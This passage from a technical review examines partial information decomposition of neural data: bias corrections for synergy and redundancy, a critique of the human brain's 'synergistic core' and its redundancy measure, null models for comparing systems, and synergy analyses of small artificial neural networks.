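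The corrected rankings also have limits. The monkey dataset consists of 83 pairs of neurons from one animal. The mouse auditory analysis used only 375 of 2,792 recorded neurons, each selected because it carried tone information that the mouse used in its decision. Selecting individually informative neurons may favour redundancy, so the result may not hold for the whole auditory cortex.

Lorenz and colleagues tested the corrections against a known answer using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields produced by brain activity. Thirty people each viewed discs at varying angles in 519 to 864 trials. Brain activity in the 150 milliseconds before a disc appears cannot carry information about its angle, so the true value of every atom must be zero.

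The sources were three visual areas, V1, V2 and V3, with activity and angle each divided into three levels. Because there were three sources, the researchers had to use MMI instead of BROJA. They measured three-way synergy, the information available only from all three areas together. The plug-in estimates showed clear joint information and synergy before the disc appeared, and every correction removed both.

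This is a better test of extrapolation than of shuffling. Shuffle subtraction assumes that the bias is the same as in data without information. The activity before the disc contains no information, so the method should succeed almost automatically.

After the disc appeared, the bias in the three-way synergy was about 17 times the corrected value. The plug-in estimates showed both synergy and redundancy, with more synergy, but after correction both were small and neither was statistically significant.

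### Gaussian data and a disputed correction

For brain scans and other continuous signals, researchers often use a Gaussian PID, which requires a covariance matrix instead of a table of probabilities. The bias then grows faster than linearly with the number of dimensions of each variable, such as the number of brain regions in each group, and it grows faster for synergy than for redundancy. Lorenz and colleagues found the bias negligible in fMRI analyses that use one region per variable.

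Their corrections worked well when N was greater than 12 × d, which is more than four samples for each of the 3d dimensions of the target and two sources. Groups of 20 regions therefore need more than 240 samples.

Extrapolation does not suit the Gaussian case because the bias does not follow a simple curve in 1/N. Lorenz and colleagues replace it with resampling:

1. Estimate the covariance matrix from the data and calculate the atoms from it.
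2. Generate N artificial samples from a Gaussian distribution with that matrix, estimate a new matrix from them, and calculate the atoms again.
3. Repeat this 20 times. The average increase from the first calculation to the later ones is the estimated bias.

The merged Gaussian correction is the plain average of the resampling and shuffling corrections. Lorenz and colleagues tested it on resting fMRI scans from 100 people, using groups of 20 regions and 256 scan frames. The bias was about 35 per cent of the corrected value for synergy and 10 per cent for redundancy.

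These percentages may be too low. The scanner recorded a frame every 0.72 seconds, and the researchers filtered out fluctuations faster than about one cycle every 11 seconds, so neighbouring frames are nearly the same. Shuffling and resampling both estimate the bias as if the frames were independent. If the 256 frames provide much less evidence than 256 independent frames would, both corrections would remove too little bias, even though they agree.

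An earlier correction came from Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues (2023) in *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition*, who also developed the Gaussian version of BROJA that Lorenz and colleagues use. They already had a formula for the bias of the joint and single-source informations, but it does not determine the bias of the atoms. They therefore assumed that the union information has the same percentage bias as the joint information:

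corrected union = plug-in union × (corrected joint / plug-in joint)

Lorenz and colleagues argue that this correction removes too much from the union information, whose percentage bias is usually much smaller than that of the joint information. Suppose the true joint information is 10 bits and each source alone carries 5 bits. If the union information is 7 bits, synergy and redundancy are both 3 bits. Now suppose that limited data raise the estimate of the joint information to 15 bits but that of the union information only to 8. The correction reduces both estimates by a third, to 10 and 5.3 bits, which makes synergy and redundancy both 4.7 bits. The corrected synergy is closer to the true value than the plug-in estimate of 7 bits, but it is still more than 50% too high.

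In simulations by Lorenz and colleagues, the errors left by this correction could reach 30 to 40 per cent of the true joint information. Venkatesh and colleagues had tested their method on several of the same artificial systems, with 10 and 20 dimensions per variable, and judged it more favourably. They reported poor results only when both sources carried purely unique information. In that case the correction left too much synergy and redundancy, as expected from Lorenz and colleagues' argument, so the original tests partly support the criticism. Venkatesh and colleagues had described their method as heuristic, and the newer corrections look like the better choice.

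The dispute is relevant to a finding from the 2023 paper. Mice watched a series of flashed images and earned water by responding when the image changed. Two higher visual areas carried more redundant information about activity in the primary visual cortex when the image changed than when it stayed the same. Venkatesh and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal numbers of trials, and the difference remained. Their correction could still exaggerate the difference, because the remaining error increases with the total information. But in the example above, doubling the true information only raises the error from 1.7 to 2 bits, so this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

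The two groups also disagree about using Gaussian PID for spikes. Venkatesh and colleagues considered it reasonable because it came close to the true atoms for simulated spike counts. Lorenz and colleagues advise against it for spikes or a discrete set of stimuli, after obtaining extremely low information values in two of their three spiking datasets.

### Correction at thousands of dimensions

Correction by resampling takes a lot of computing, because each analysis needs one decomposition of the original data and 40 of shuffled or artificial data. Every Gaussian BROJA decomposition with a multidimensional target required a numerical search until October 2026, when Sheelo, Golan and Pakman replaced the search with a formula in *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form*.

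The formula compares how much uncertainty about the target remains after an observer learns each source. It finds a set of directions in the target's space that can be considered separately, and calculates for each direction i the ratio λᵢ of the variance that remains given X₂ to the variance that remains given X₁. The unique information of X₁ is then

U₁ = ½ Σ max(0, log₂ λᵢ)

A direction adds to U₁ if X₁ leaves less variance unexplained along it than X₂, and to U₂ if X₂ leaves less. A one-dimensional target has only one direction, so at most one source can have unique information, which agrees with Barrett's theorem.

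Sheelo and colleagues used the formula on fMRI scans of eight people who had each viewed about 9,000 natural images. The sources were the left and right primary visual cortex, and the target was a later visual area, hV4, in one hemisphere. Together the three regions had 2,813 to 3,704 dimensions. Computing all 656 decompositions took 14.5 minutes, compared with a projected 21 days for the fastest earlier method.

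For the left hV4, the merged correction reduced mean synergy from 73.4 to 23.6 bits and mean joint information from 242.2 to 115.1 bits. The results for the right hV4 were almost the same. If the correction is accurate, more than half of the original joint information and about two thirds of the synergy were artefacts. After correction, redundancy was the largest atom, at about 51 bits.

Shuffled data support the size of the correction. When the target was shuffled, the plug-in joint information for the left hV4 was 127.2 bits, almost exactly the amount that the correction had removed from the real data. After correction, the atoms of the shuffled data averaged within about 1 bit of zero. However, this tests the correction only when there is no real information about the target.

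The study also had fewer images than the sampling rule requires, so the 23.6 bits is a provisional estimate. If we apply the rule to regions of unequal size, it requires four samples per dimension, but these participants had only 2.7 to 3.4. Sheelo and colleagues say the correction still needs validation at these sample sizes, and they present the analysis as a demonstration of speed, not as a finding about the visual cortex.

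### How biased are the slice culture results?

The studies of mouse slice cultures used plug-in probabilities. Timme and colleagues counted how often each joint state occurred during an hour of recording. If two thirds of the synergy in the hV4 analysis was probably false, the synergy in the cultures needs checking too.

The formula from Ince and colleagues gives a rough estimate. The lower ends of Timme and colleagues' two time windows are 1.6 and 3.5 milliseconds. If the bins were that wide, an hour would contain about 2.25 million of the shorter bins or 1.03 million of the longer ones. The receiver's next state, its past and the two senders' pasts are all binary.

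For each of the receiver's two past states, the formula applies to a target with two values and a pair of senders with four joint states. Each case contributes (2 − 1)(4 − 1) = 3, so the bias of the pair's joint transfer entropy is

6 / (2N ln 2) ≈ 4.3 / N bits

The false information is about 2 millionths of a bit at the shorter timescale and 4 millionths at the longer one. A receiver firing at the average rate of 2.1 spikes a second has an entropy of about 0.03 or 0.06 bits per bin, respectively. Even if all the false information counted as synergy, it would be less than 0.0001 of the receiver's entropy. Faber and colleagues reported a typical synergy of 0.025 of the receiver's entropy, over 300 times as much.

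The formula assumes that every joint state occurs many times, which isn't true here. Two unrelated neurons with average firing rates would fire in the same 1.6-millisecond bin about 25 times an hour, but three would do so less than once in ten hours. States that almost never occur add little bias, so counting them in full probably overestimates the bias.

Bursts increase the bias because neighbouring bins within a burst are not independent, which reduces the effective number of samples. But the bias would be as large as the typical synergy only if the whole hour of data contained only as much evidence as about ten seconds of independent bins.

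The bias is low largely because the spike trains are described coarsely. If the researchers had described each neuron's past with three bins instead of one, each past would have had eight possible states. By the same calculation, the bias could then be 84 times as large, or about 0.5 per cent of the receiver's entropy.

The differences between groups of triads also seem robust to this bias for neurons with average firing rates. Equal bias in both groups would shrink the ratio between them, so correcting for it would slightly increase the 2.7-fold difference that Newman and colleagues highlight between rich clubs and the rest of the network. Faber and colleagues found the most synergy in triads made up entirely of rich-club neurons. Every triad in a recording has the same number of bins and states, so bias could produce this pattern only if the receivers in those triads had unusually low firing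 rates.

The bias can be larger for quiet receivers, because the researchers divided synergy by the receiver's entropy. At a tenth of the average firing rate, the upper estimate of the bias rises to about 0.0005 of the entropy. For a neuron with 100 spikes in the hour, the minimum for inclusion, the upper estimate is about 0.003. That is close to the decrease of 0.004 that Sherrill and colleagues found between triads with no feedback links and those with two.

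The bias would even push toward that result, since receivers with fewer feedback links tend to have lower entropy. It could explain the decrease only if most receivers without feedback links fired near the minimum rate, which seems unlikely. A reanalysis with corrected values would still be worthwhile.

The 2020 study by Sherrill and colleagues also has fewer samples at long timescales. With one-second bins, for example, an hour provides only 3,600 samples, and the upper estimate of the bias rises to 0.0012 bits. Sampling error could therefore affect the reported fall in synergy at long timescales more than the results at a few milliseconds.

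## The synergistic core of the human brain and the problem of comparing systems

Functional MRI (fMRI) covers the whole brain, but in less detail than single-cell recordings. It tracks changes in blood oxygen, which lag a few seconds behind neural activity. In *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*, Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2022) used fMRI to rank brain regions by how high their synergy is relative to their redundancy. Synergy was relatively high in association areas, which draw on many other regions and support abilities such as memory and social reasoning, while redundancy was relatively high in sensory and motor areas. Researchers have since applied the same kind of ranking to large language models.

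### Sixteen atoms for two regions

A pair of brain regions has no obvious target. Integrated information decomposition (ΦID), which Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2025) set out in *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, treats the pair's past as the sources and its future as the target. The total to divide is

I(X₁, X₂; X₁′, X₂′)

where the primes mark the later states. Ordinary PID could split this total by how the past carries it, but would treat the future as a single block. ΦID also splits it by how the future carries it, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 atoms. For example, Un₁→Un₂ is information that only region 1 had before and only region 2 has afterwards. Red→Red is information that both regions had and both still have, and Syn→Syn is information that only their joint state carries, before and after.

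Mediano and colleagues illustrate Syn→Syn with two bits that change at random but always keep the same parity, so if they differ now, they will differ at the next step. Neither bit alone helps predict the future of either one, but the two together determine the future parity, which is 1 bit of Syn→Syn.

For one pair of regions, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Calculate nine mutual informations, between the past of region 1, region 2 or both and the future of region 1, region 2 or both.
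2. Calculate six ordinary redundancies. Three are what the two pasts share about each of the three futures, and three are what the two futures share about each of the three pasts.
3. These 15 equations are one short of what 16 atoms require, so fix Red→Red separately. Luppi and colleagues set it to the smallest of the four informations between one region's past and one region's future.
4. Solve for the remaining atoms.

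Steps 2 and 3 need a redundancy measure, and Luppi and colleagues used MMI for both. They then kept only two atoms, calling Red→Red "redundancy" and Syn→Syn "synergy". This synergy differs from the one in the slice culture studies, which relied on transfer entropy. Mediano and colleagues show that transfer entropy does not include Syn→Syn.

### Ranking 232 regions

Luppi and colleagues used resting scans of 100 unrelated adults from the Human Connectome Project, each 15 minutes long with a frame every 0.72 seconds. They divided each brain into 200 cortical and 32 subcortical regions, corrected the signals for the slow blood response, and decomposed every pair of regions. They averaged the results across people, summed each region's synergy with all the others, and ranked the regions by this sum. They did the same for redundancy, then subtracted each region's redundancy rank from its synergy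 rank. A region ranked 200th from the bottom in synergy and 50th from the bottom in redundancy would score +150.

The default mode and fronto-parietal networks scored high, as did the "limbic" regions at the front and base of the brain. The somatomotor and salience networks and most visual regions scored low. Luppi and colleagues compared the map with a database of thousands of published fMRI studies, organised by topic. High-scoring regions matched topics such as social cognition, memory and cognitive control, while low-scoring ones matched hearing, vision and motion.

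The pattern held with the cortex divided into 308 equal areas or the whole brain divided into 129 regions. It also held without the correction for the blood response, and with each signal reduced to two values, above or below its mean. These checks all used the same 100 scans, but a separate dataset of 19 sessions from 10 awake macaques gave a broadly similar map. The main exception was the prefrontal cortex, which tended towards redundancy in macaques but was among the most synergistic areas in humans.

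Luppi and colleagues point out that a low score does not mean that a region has more redundancy than synergy. In a version of the analysis with 83 regions, synergy made up 93.7 per cent of the total information in humans and redundancy only 1.2 per cent. Synergy also varies little. It averaged 2.41 between regions in the same network and 2.47 between regions in different networks, a difference of 2.5 per cent, while redundancy averaged 0.087 and 0.026, a more than threefold difference. Ranking gives the proportionally small variation in synergy the same weight as the much larger variation in redundancy.

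The near-uniform synergy also explains one of the paper's network results. Luppi and colleagues report a global efficiency of 2.47 for the synergy network and 0.07 for the redundancy network. Global efficiency measures how short the routes between regions are, counting strong connections as short. If all connections are about equally strong, the direct route is always the shortest, and the efficiency equals the average connection strength. The synergy network's higher efficiency therefore mostly reflects its larger values.

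### Links to genes and evolution

Luppi and colleagues then compared the scores with other maps of the brain. Regions with high scores had expanded more in humans relative to chimpanzees, and had higher expression of brain genes that changed unusually fast in human evolution. To see whether synergy was responsible, the researchers repeated the comparisons with three artificial rankings. The first rewired the synergy connections at random. The second replaced the synergy ranks with random numbers that had the same negative correlation with the redundancy ranks, about −0.40. The third recalculated everything from phase-randomised signals, which keep each region's rhythm but remove its correlation with other regions.

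The table gives each map's rank correlation with the real scores, the artificial scores, and ordinary functional connectivity, which is a region's summed correlation with all other regions.

| Brain map | Real scores | Rewired synergy | Random ranks, same anticorrelation | Phase-randomised signals | Functional connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical expansion | 0.40 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.09 | −0.18 |
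| Fast-evolving brain genes | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.01 | −0.38 |
| Synaptic density, first component | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| Synaptic density, second component | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.21 | −0.13 |
| Sugar use beyond oxygen use | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.26 | −0.11 |
| Diversity of receptors | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.54 | −0.16 | −0.52 |

The links to cortical expansion and fast-evolving genes hold up well under this test. The link to receptor diversity fails it, because random ranks reproduce the link exactly and ordinary connectivity gives one nearly as strong with the opposite sign. The link to the second component of synaptic density also fails. Luppi and colleagues nevertheless count both receptor diversity and this component among the biological underpinnings of synergy.

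### Sampling bias is a minor problem here

Lorenz and colleagues found the bias negligible in fMRI analyses with one region per variable. ΦID uses a two-dimensional target, which raises the bias somewhat. A scan has about 1,200 frames, but because the signals change slowly, these may be equivalent to only about 140 independent frames. The expected bias in the total information would then be roughly 4 / (2 × 140) = 0.014 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). That is less than 1 per cent of the average synergy, and the bias would be similar for most pairs, so it should have little effect on the ranks.

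### Two coins that never move

The choice of MMI is a much more serious problem. Luppi and colleagues justify it with Barrett's result for Gaussian variables, but that result covers only single-variable targets, and two of the six redundancies in step 2 have the joint state of both regions as their target.

To see how much this matters, suppose each region is a coin that is equally likely to show heads or tails but then never moves. Each coin's past provides 1 bit about its own future and nothing about the other coin's, so the total is 2 bits and Red→Red is zero. But each coin also provides 1 bit about the joint future, and MMI counts that whole bit as shared, just as it does for the two-bit copy. The equations then give 2 bits for Syn→Syn and −1 bit for four other atoms, so all the information in two unrelated coins would count as synergy. If the redundancy about the joint states is zero,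 as it is under BROJA, there is no synergy, and Un₁→Un₁ and Un₂→Un₂ are 1 bit each.

Brain signals at rest are similar to these coins. They change slowly, so each region's activity is a good predictor of its next frame, and most pairs of regions are only weakly correlated. This may be why synergy makes up nearly all of the total.

Under MMI, a pair of unrelated signals has synergy equal to twice the information that the less persistent one carries about its own future. Regions whose activity changes slowly would therefore tend to rank high in synergy. If two equally persistent Gaussian signals are correlated but neither influences the other, synergy equals the total information minus the redundancy, so a stronger correlation raises redundancy and lowers synergy by the same amount. The map could thus partly reflect two familiar properties, namely how slowly a region's activity changes and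 how strongly it correlates with other regions. In the real data, functional connectivity had an average correlation of 0.62 with redundancy and −0.29 with synergy.

The artificial rankings in the table are some evidence against this explanation. Phase-randomised signals preserve the persistence, and the random anticorrelated ranks preserve the opposition between synergy and redundancy, but neither reproduces the links to cortical expansion or genes. However, none of the three rankings preserves both properties. A stricter null model would preserve each region's persistence and its correlations with other regions, without any region influencing another.

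The checks on the map itself changed the regions and how the signals were processed but not the redundancy measure, so they don't show whether association areas would still stand out under BROJA.

### Noise changes the mix of atoms

Comparing two brains, two species or two states of the same brain is also difficult. *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems* (Liardi, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) shows that the balance between synergy and redundancy can change when only the amount of noise changes.

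In their example, the target is the average of two sources plus noise. Each source has a variance of 20, and their covariance is 10. With a noise variance of 1, the sources together carry 2 bits of information about the target, which MMI splits into 1.12 bits of synergy and 0.88 of redundancy. With a noise variance of 10, the total falls to 0.66 bits, of which 0.23 are synergy and 0.43 are redundancy. The sources combine in the same way in both cases, but a researcher would describe the first system as mostly synergistic and the second as mostly redundant.

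Dividing by the total information does not help, since synergy's share still falls from 56 to 35 per cent. As the noise approaches zero, the two sources together determine the target almost exactly, and for continuous variables their joint information about the target grows without limit. Each source alone provides only finite information because the other's contribution remains unknown, so the growing remainder must be synergy. When Liardi and colleagues generated 10,000 random Gaussian systems with a total of 1 nat, unique information dominated in most of them, whereas synergy dominated in most systems at 3 nats.

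### Comparing a system with random ones

Their solution is a procedure called NuMIT, short for Null Models for Information Theory:

1. Calculate the total information and the atoms of the real system.
2. Generate a system with random connection strengths and random correlations between its sources, then adjust its noise until its total information matches that of the real system.
3. Calculate the atoms of this random system, and repeat the process many times.
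4. Report the share of random systems that have a lower value of each atom than the real system.

The atoms in the averaging example can be calculated exactly. Once the total is fixed, they depend only on how closely each source correlates with the noise-free part of the target. The squared correlation is 0.75 for both sources, whatever the noise. Both squared correlations are higher than this in a third of the random systems, which therefore have more redundancy, and lower in about 16 per cent, which have more synergy.

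| | Noise variance 1 | Noise variance 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Total information | 2.00 bits | 0.66 bits |
| Synergy | 1.12 bits | 0.23 bits |
| Redundancy | 0.88 bits | 0.43 bits |
| Synergy as a share of the total | 56% | 35% |
| Redundancy as a share of the total | 44% | 65% |
| Percentile of synergy | 84 | 84 |
| Percentile of redundancy | 67 | 67 |

The percentiles stay the same because the noise does not affect the correlations that determine them. They differ from shares because they compare each atom with its values in random systems that have the same total. In the noisier system, synergy is the smaller of the two atoms but is higher than in 84 per cent of those random systems.

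Noise does destroy synergy measured in bits, so NuMIT removes something genuine when it cancels this effect. A researcher who wants to know how much synergistic information a target receives should therefore report bits. NuMIT is for determining whether two systems combine their sources differently.

The percentiles are also less stable with other measures. In an earlier version of the paper, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024) varied the noise in the same example under I_ccs and I_dep. The percentile of redundancy drifted upwards under I_ccs, and the percentile of synergy dropped suddenly under I_dep when the synergy itself reached zero.

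### Three drugs, three ways of comparing

Liardi and colleagues applied the procedure to MEG recordings of people at rest after taking LSD (15 people), ketamine (19) or psilocybin (14), and of the same people after a placebo. For every session, they drew 1,000 random sets of 10 brain regions and divided each set into two groups of five. The pasts of the two groups were the sources, and the joint future of all ten regions was the target. They fitted a linear model that predicts each time step from the one before. Rescaling the model's noise doesn't change the total information, so they matched the totals by adjusting how strongly the past influences the future.

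The conclusion depended on how they compared the sessions:

| Comparison | Drug relative to placebo, under MMI |
|---|---|
| Atoms in raw units | All atoms lower with all three drugs |
| Atoms divided by total information | Mostly no significant change, and no consistent pattern across drugs |
| Percentiles among random systems | Synergy higher and redundancy lower with all three drugs |

The fall in the raw atoms is unsurprising because the drugs lowered the total information. Synergy was lower overall, but the percentiles show that it was higher than expected for that reduced total. A claim that psychedelics "increase synergy" based on this evidence needs that qualification.

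The earlier version of the paper repeated the MEG analysis with I_ccs and I_dep. The raw atoms and the shares of the total often disagreed with the MMI results, but Liardi and colleagues again found higher synergy percentiles with all three drugs. The agreement on percentiles is informative because the target has ten dimensions, so Barrett's theorem does not apply.

Agreement about individual people is harder to judge. For each person, Liardi and colleagues compared the change in synergy under MMI with the change under I_ccs. When they measured synergy as a share of the total, the correlations were 0.07 for LSD, 0.22 for ketamine and −0.44 for psilocybin. When they used percentiles, the correlations rose to 0.69, 0.74 and 0.79. But in the model that pooled all three drugs, which the researchers treat as their main test, the correlation for synergy rose only from −0.10 with shares to 0.11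 with percentiles. That improvement was significant, but the correlation is still weak. For MMI and I_dep, the correlation under psilocybin fell slightly with percentiles, from 0.63 to 0.58.

The percentiles also depend on which random systems a researcher generates. Liardi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what a biologically realistic null model of the brain would be, but their results changed little when they altered the settings. *Synergy mediates long-range correlations in the visual cortex near criticality* (2026) adapts the method to pairs of neurons, using random on-off processes instead of Gaussian systems and z-scores instead of percentiles.

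### Humans and macaques

The 2022 study compares species by dividing each atom by the total information, the method that failed in the averaging example. Synergy's share was 93.7 per cent in humans and 90.1 per cent in macaques, and redundancy's share was about the same in both. The difference between the species is large compared with the variation within them, but the scans also differed. The macaque scans recorded a frame every 2.6 seconds and the human scans every 0.72 seconds, so the macaque signals had more time to change between frames.

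Luppi and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. The difference between the species remained when they filtered both sets of signals in the same way, and when they included only the 28 people whose functional connectivity was in the macaques' range. When they simulated human scans at the slower rate, synergy's share was still higher than in the macaques, but redundancy's share was higher too, which differs from the original pattern. None of these checks matched total information between the species.

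The coin example suggests another possible explanation. Under MMI, two unrelated signals reach 100 per cent synergy only if they are equally persistent. If one region holds two coins and the other holds one, the share is 67 per cent. A higher share in humans could therefore mean that human brain regions are more alike in how slowly their activity changes. Matching the totals would not rule this out, and Liardi and colleagues mention extending NuMIT to ΦID only as a possible next step. The claim that human evolution favoured synergy is therefore better supported by the maps of cortical expansion and genes than by the comparison with macaques.

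In their review *Translating Measures onto Mechanisms*, Rebbin, Down and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers often claim more about the function of synergy in the brain than their arguments support. The review does not test the synergistic core with new data. It recommends separating how strongly variables interact from whether redundancy or synergy dominates. For example, three identical coins and three coins linked by an XOR rule interact equally strongly, since each coin shares 1 bit with the other two taken together, but the first set is purely redundant and the second purely synergistic. The raw synergy behind the 2022 ranking does not separate the strength of interaction from the balance between redundancy and synergy, because it also rises with the total information.

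Luppi and colleagues describe synergy as a measure of how brain regions "mutually influence each other's activity over time". The two motionless coins have the maximum share of synergy under the same method, even though they don't influence each other at all. Rebbin and colleagues say future work should prioritize experiments that intervene in the brain. Only such experiments could show directly whether association areas combine information in a way that sensory areas do not.

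## Small artificial networks whose task and wiring are known

Checking what a synergy value means is much easier in a small artificial network, because researchers can record every neuron, disable any of them, and compare the results with a task they chose. Much of this work dates from 2022 to 2024. Researchers have since moved on to large language models and to small networks whose neurons learn by increasing a chosen atom. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning (2026)*, which studies large language models, also relies on disabling components.

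### Removing synergistic neurons

In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2024), Proca, Rosas and colleagues examined when networks become synergistic and what happens when they lose their most synergistic neurons. Co-authors Andrea Luppi and Pedro Mediano had worked on the synergistic core of the human brain.

The first networks had two hidden layers of ten neurons each and learned either an XOR gate or a COPY gate, which outputs its first input and ignores its second. Each decomposition used two neurons in the same layer as sources and the joint state of the whole next layer as the target. The researchers averaged synergy and redundancy over all pairs and expressed them as shares of the mutual information. They used MMI for the main results and repeated the analysis with I_min.

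Some of the networks learned with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step. Dropout raised redundancy in the hidden layers for both gates. After training, the researchers removed neurons one by one, starting with either the most or the least synergistic. Performance fell further when they removed the most synergistic neurons first, especially in the XOR networks.

Dropout made the networks more robust to losing neurons. COPY networks trained with it kept working until they had lost more than half of their neurons, even when the most synergistic ones were removed first. XOR networks could lose more of their least synergistic neurons than without dropout, but remained sensitive to the loss of the most synergistic ones. The results were similar with 20 neurons per layer.

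Synergy therefore predicted the effect of an intervention, which could not be tested from the recordings of brains and cultures. But average activity, a much simpler statistic, might have predicted it equally well. The neurons output zero unless their input is positive, so some may never become active. Such neurons have zero synergy because they add nothing to what other neurons provide, and removing them has no effect. They would also rank last by average activity. Proca and colleagues did not compare synergy with activity, connection strength or the information each neuron carries alone.

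The choice of measure also matters because the target is a whole layer. Suppose one neuron carries the first input, another carries the second, and the next layer preserves both. This is the two-bit copy, in which MMI and I_min find synergy but BROJA does not. A neuron that MMI and I_min label synergistic may therefore just carry information that no other neuron carries, and removing such a neuron should do more damage. The agreement between MMI and I_min cannot rule this out, since both find synergy in the copy.

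### Learning several tasks

Proca and colleagues then trained simulated agents to choose between a pit in front of them and one behind. The barriers around the agent represented the inputs of a logic gate, and the gate's output determined which pit held the reward. Synergy rose when agents that had learned a two-input XOR moved on to a three-input version (p < 0.01), although they did not master it. Synergy did not rise when the new task only placed the reward further away.

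This comparison separates the effect of learning a new rule from the effect of training for longer. The researchers also tested the agents on the same set of situations before and after the second task, so a larger set of inputs does not explain the rise. However, any two inputs to a three-input XOR together give no information about its output. An analysis of pairs therefore cannot detect the synergy that the task itself requires, so the increase must reflect how the network's layers encode the inputs.

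In the last experiment, recurrent networks of ten neurons had to decide which of two stimuli was stronger. The stimuli arrived through one of two groups of input channels, called modalities, and in some tasks the other group carried stimuli that the network had to ignore. Each network learned two tasks. When training alternated between the tasks, synergy was higher if the tasks used different modalities than if they used the same one (p < 0.0001). When networks instead learned tasks with different modalities one after the other, they partly forgot the first task and had lower accuracy and synergy.

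The main text reports significance levels and graphs instead of effect sizes. The comparison between pairs of tasks covered 60 networks, and the design implies that 20 of them learned tasks with the same modality and 40 learned tasks with different modalities. With groups of that size, the p-value corresponds to a difference of at least 1.1 standard deviations. That is large compared with the variation between networks, but it doesn't show how much of the information was synergistic.

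Proca and colleagues conclude that synergy supports the integration of modalities. But the correct answer in every task depended on only one modality, so the networks had to switch between modalities rather than combine them. They might have done this with separate neurons for each modality, which Proca and colleagues associate with unique information. MMI, the only measure used in this experiment, can count such neurons as synergistic, as it does in the two-bit copy. The result therefore shows that networks handling two modalities encode information differently, but not that their neurons cooperate more. The problem extends beyond this study, since *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition (2026)* still describes MMI as a common choice.

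### How many neurons hold a piece of information?

Instead of averaging over pairs, Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, decomposed the information in an entire layer. Their measure, representational complexity, is the average number of neurons that an observer must read together to obtain a piece of information about the label:

C = Σ m(α) Π(α) / I(T; X₁, …, Xₙ)

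Here Π(α) is the size of atom α, and m(α) is the number of neurons in the smallest group that provides it. For example, information available either from neuron 3 alone or from neurons 1 and 2 together has m = 1. C is 1 if all the information is available from single neurons, and it should equal the number of neurons in the layer if none of it is available without the whole layer.

Suppose three neurons are each independently on half the time, and the label is 1 when an odd number of them are on. Any one or two of the neurons provide no information about the label, while all three together provide 1 bit. If no atom can be negative, the whole bit has m = 3, so C is 3. But Ehrlich and colleagues used I_sx, which allows negative atoms, and obtained a C of 2.83 for neurons with eight activation levels. The same calculation for neurons with two levels gives 2.05.

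| How three neurons encode a one-bit label | Bits with m = 1 | Bits with m = 2 | Bits with m = 3 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each neuron copies the label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Odd or even number on, no negative atoms | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Odd or even number on, I_sx, eight levels | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 2.83 |
| Odd or even number on, I_sx, two levels | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 2.05 |

A value near 2 therefore doesn't mean that two neurons are enough. The number of activation levels also affects C, even when the code stays the same.

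Ehrlich and colleagues applied the measure to networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits from the standard MNIST image set. Three successive layers had only five neurons each, because six sources already produce too many atoms for a full decomposition. The researchers rounded each neuron's activation to one of eight levels during training and analysis, because information values in a noiseless network depend on how finely its activations are divided. During training, they rounded up or down at random, with the nearer level more likely.

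Across 20 training runs, C fell as the networks learned, and it was lower in each successive layer. It also fell in a larger network that classified small colour photographs, ending close to 1. The output format does not fully explain the fall, because when the researchers made the output layer use a binary code with a complexity of 1.46, C in the hidden layers still fell below that value.

The measure itself may explain part of the fall. The neurons' activation function flattens at both extremes, so training may push neurons towards their highest and lowest levels. They would then behave more like two-level neurons, for which I_sx gives a lower C in the example above. This probably cannot explain a fall almost to 1, but Ehrlich and colleagues did not repeat the analysis with another redundancy measure.

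Ehrlich and colleagues compared C with two statistics that do not require PID. One, from Kyle Reing and colleagues, tracks how uncertainty about the label falls as an observer reads more neurons. The other estimates how many dimensions the layer's activity occupies. Both declined during part of training, but neither fell consistently from layer to layer. Ehrlich and colleagues count C's consistent ordering of the layers in its favour because it fits their intuition. Since nobody knows the true complexity of these layers, the comparison cannot show which statistic is right.

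When the researchers shuffled the labels, so that a network could succeed only by memorising images, C peaked around the 200th pass through the data. C then decreased on the training images but stayed substantially higher on new ones. This difference could eventually help detect memorisation, but the experiment involved only five networks, which reached about 30 per cent accuracy on the training images.

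A full decomposition is impractical for wider layers, so Ehrlich and colleagues first sampled five neurons at random from a layer of ten. C again fell during training, but they rejected sampling because, like the analysis of triads, it misses higher-order synergy, and because neurons outside the sample can distort its results. The same objection applies to Proca and colleagues' analysis of neuron pairs, although pairwise and whole-layer values showed similar trends in their logic-gate networks.

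The alternative is to merge neurons into groups and treat each group as one source. Ehrlich and colleagues proved that with groups of d neurons, the true C lies between the grouped value and d times that value. This works reasonably well for pairs, but for 1,000 neurons in five groups, the upper limit is 200 times the lower one.

### Training neurons to increase an atom

An atom can rise and fall with performance without contributing to it, so training neurons to increase the atom tests its meaning better than correlation does. If redundancy represents agreement between two inputs, neurons trained only to increase redundancy should become good at tasks that require agreement, and neurons trained for other goals should do worse. Training is also a harder test of the formula, because it can increase the value in any way the formula allows, including ways unrelated to the intended meaning.

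Jim Kay proposed information-theoretic goals for single neurons in 1994. Abdullah Makkeh and colleagues later expressed such goals in terms of PID in *A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning (2023)*. The sources are two kinds of input to a neuron, and the target is the neuron's own output. The neuron adjusts its incoming connections to increase

G = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + a₃R + a₄S + a₅H

where H is the part of the output's entropy that the inputs do not explain. The researcher chooses the weights a₁ to a₅, and a negative weight makes the neuron reduce a term.

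Schneider, Neuhaus and colleagues (2024), in *What should a neuron aim for?*, added a third kind of input. Each hidden neuron received an image, the correct label during training, and signals from other neurons in its layer. Three sources produce 18 atoms, but the researchers began with a goal that contained only one, the information that the image and the label both provide and the other neurons do not. This goal makes sense because a useful neuron should respond to features relevant to the label without repeating what its neighbours do.

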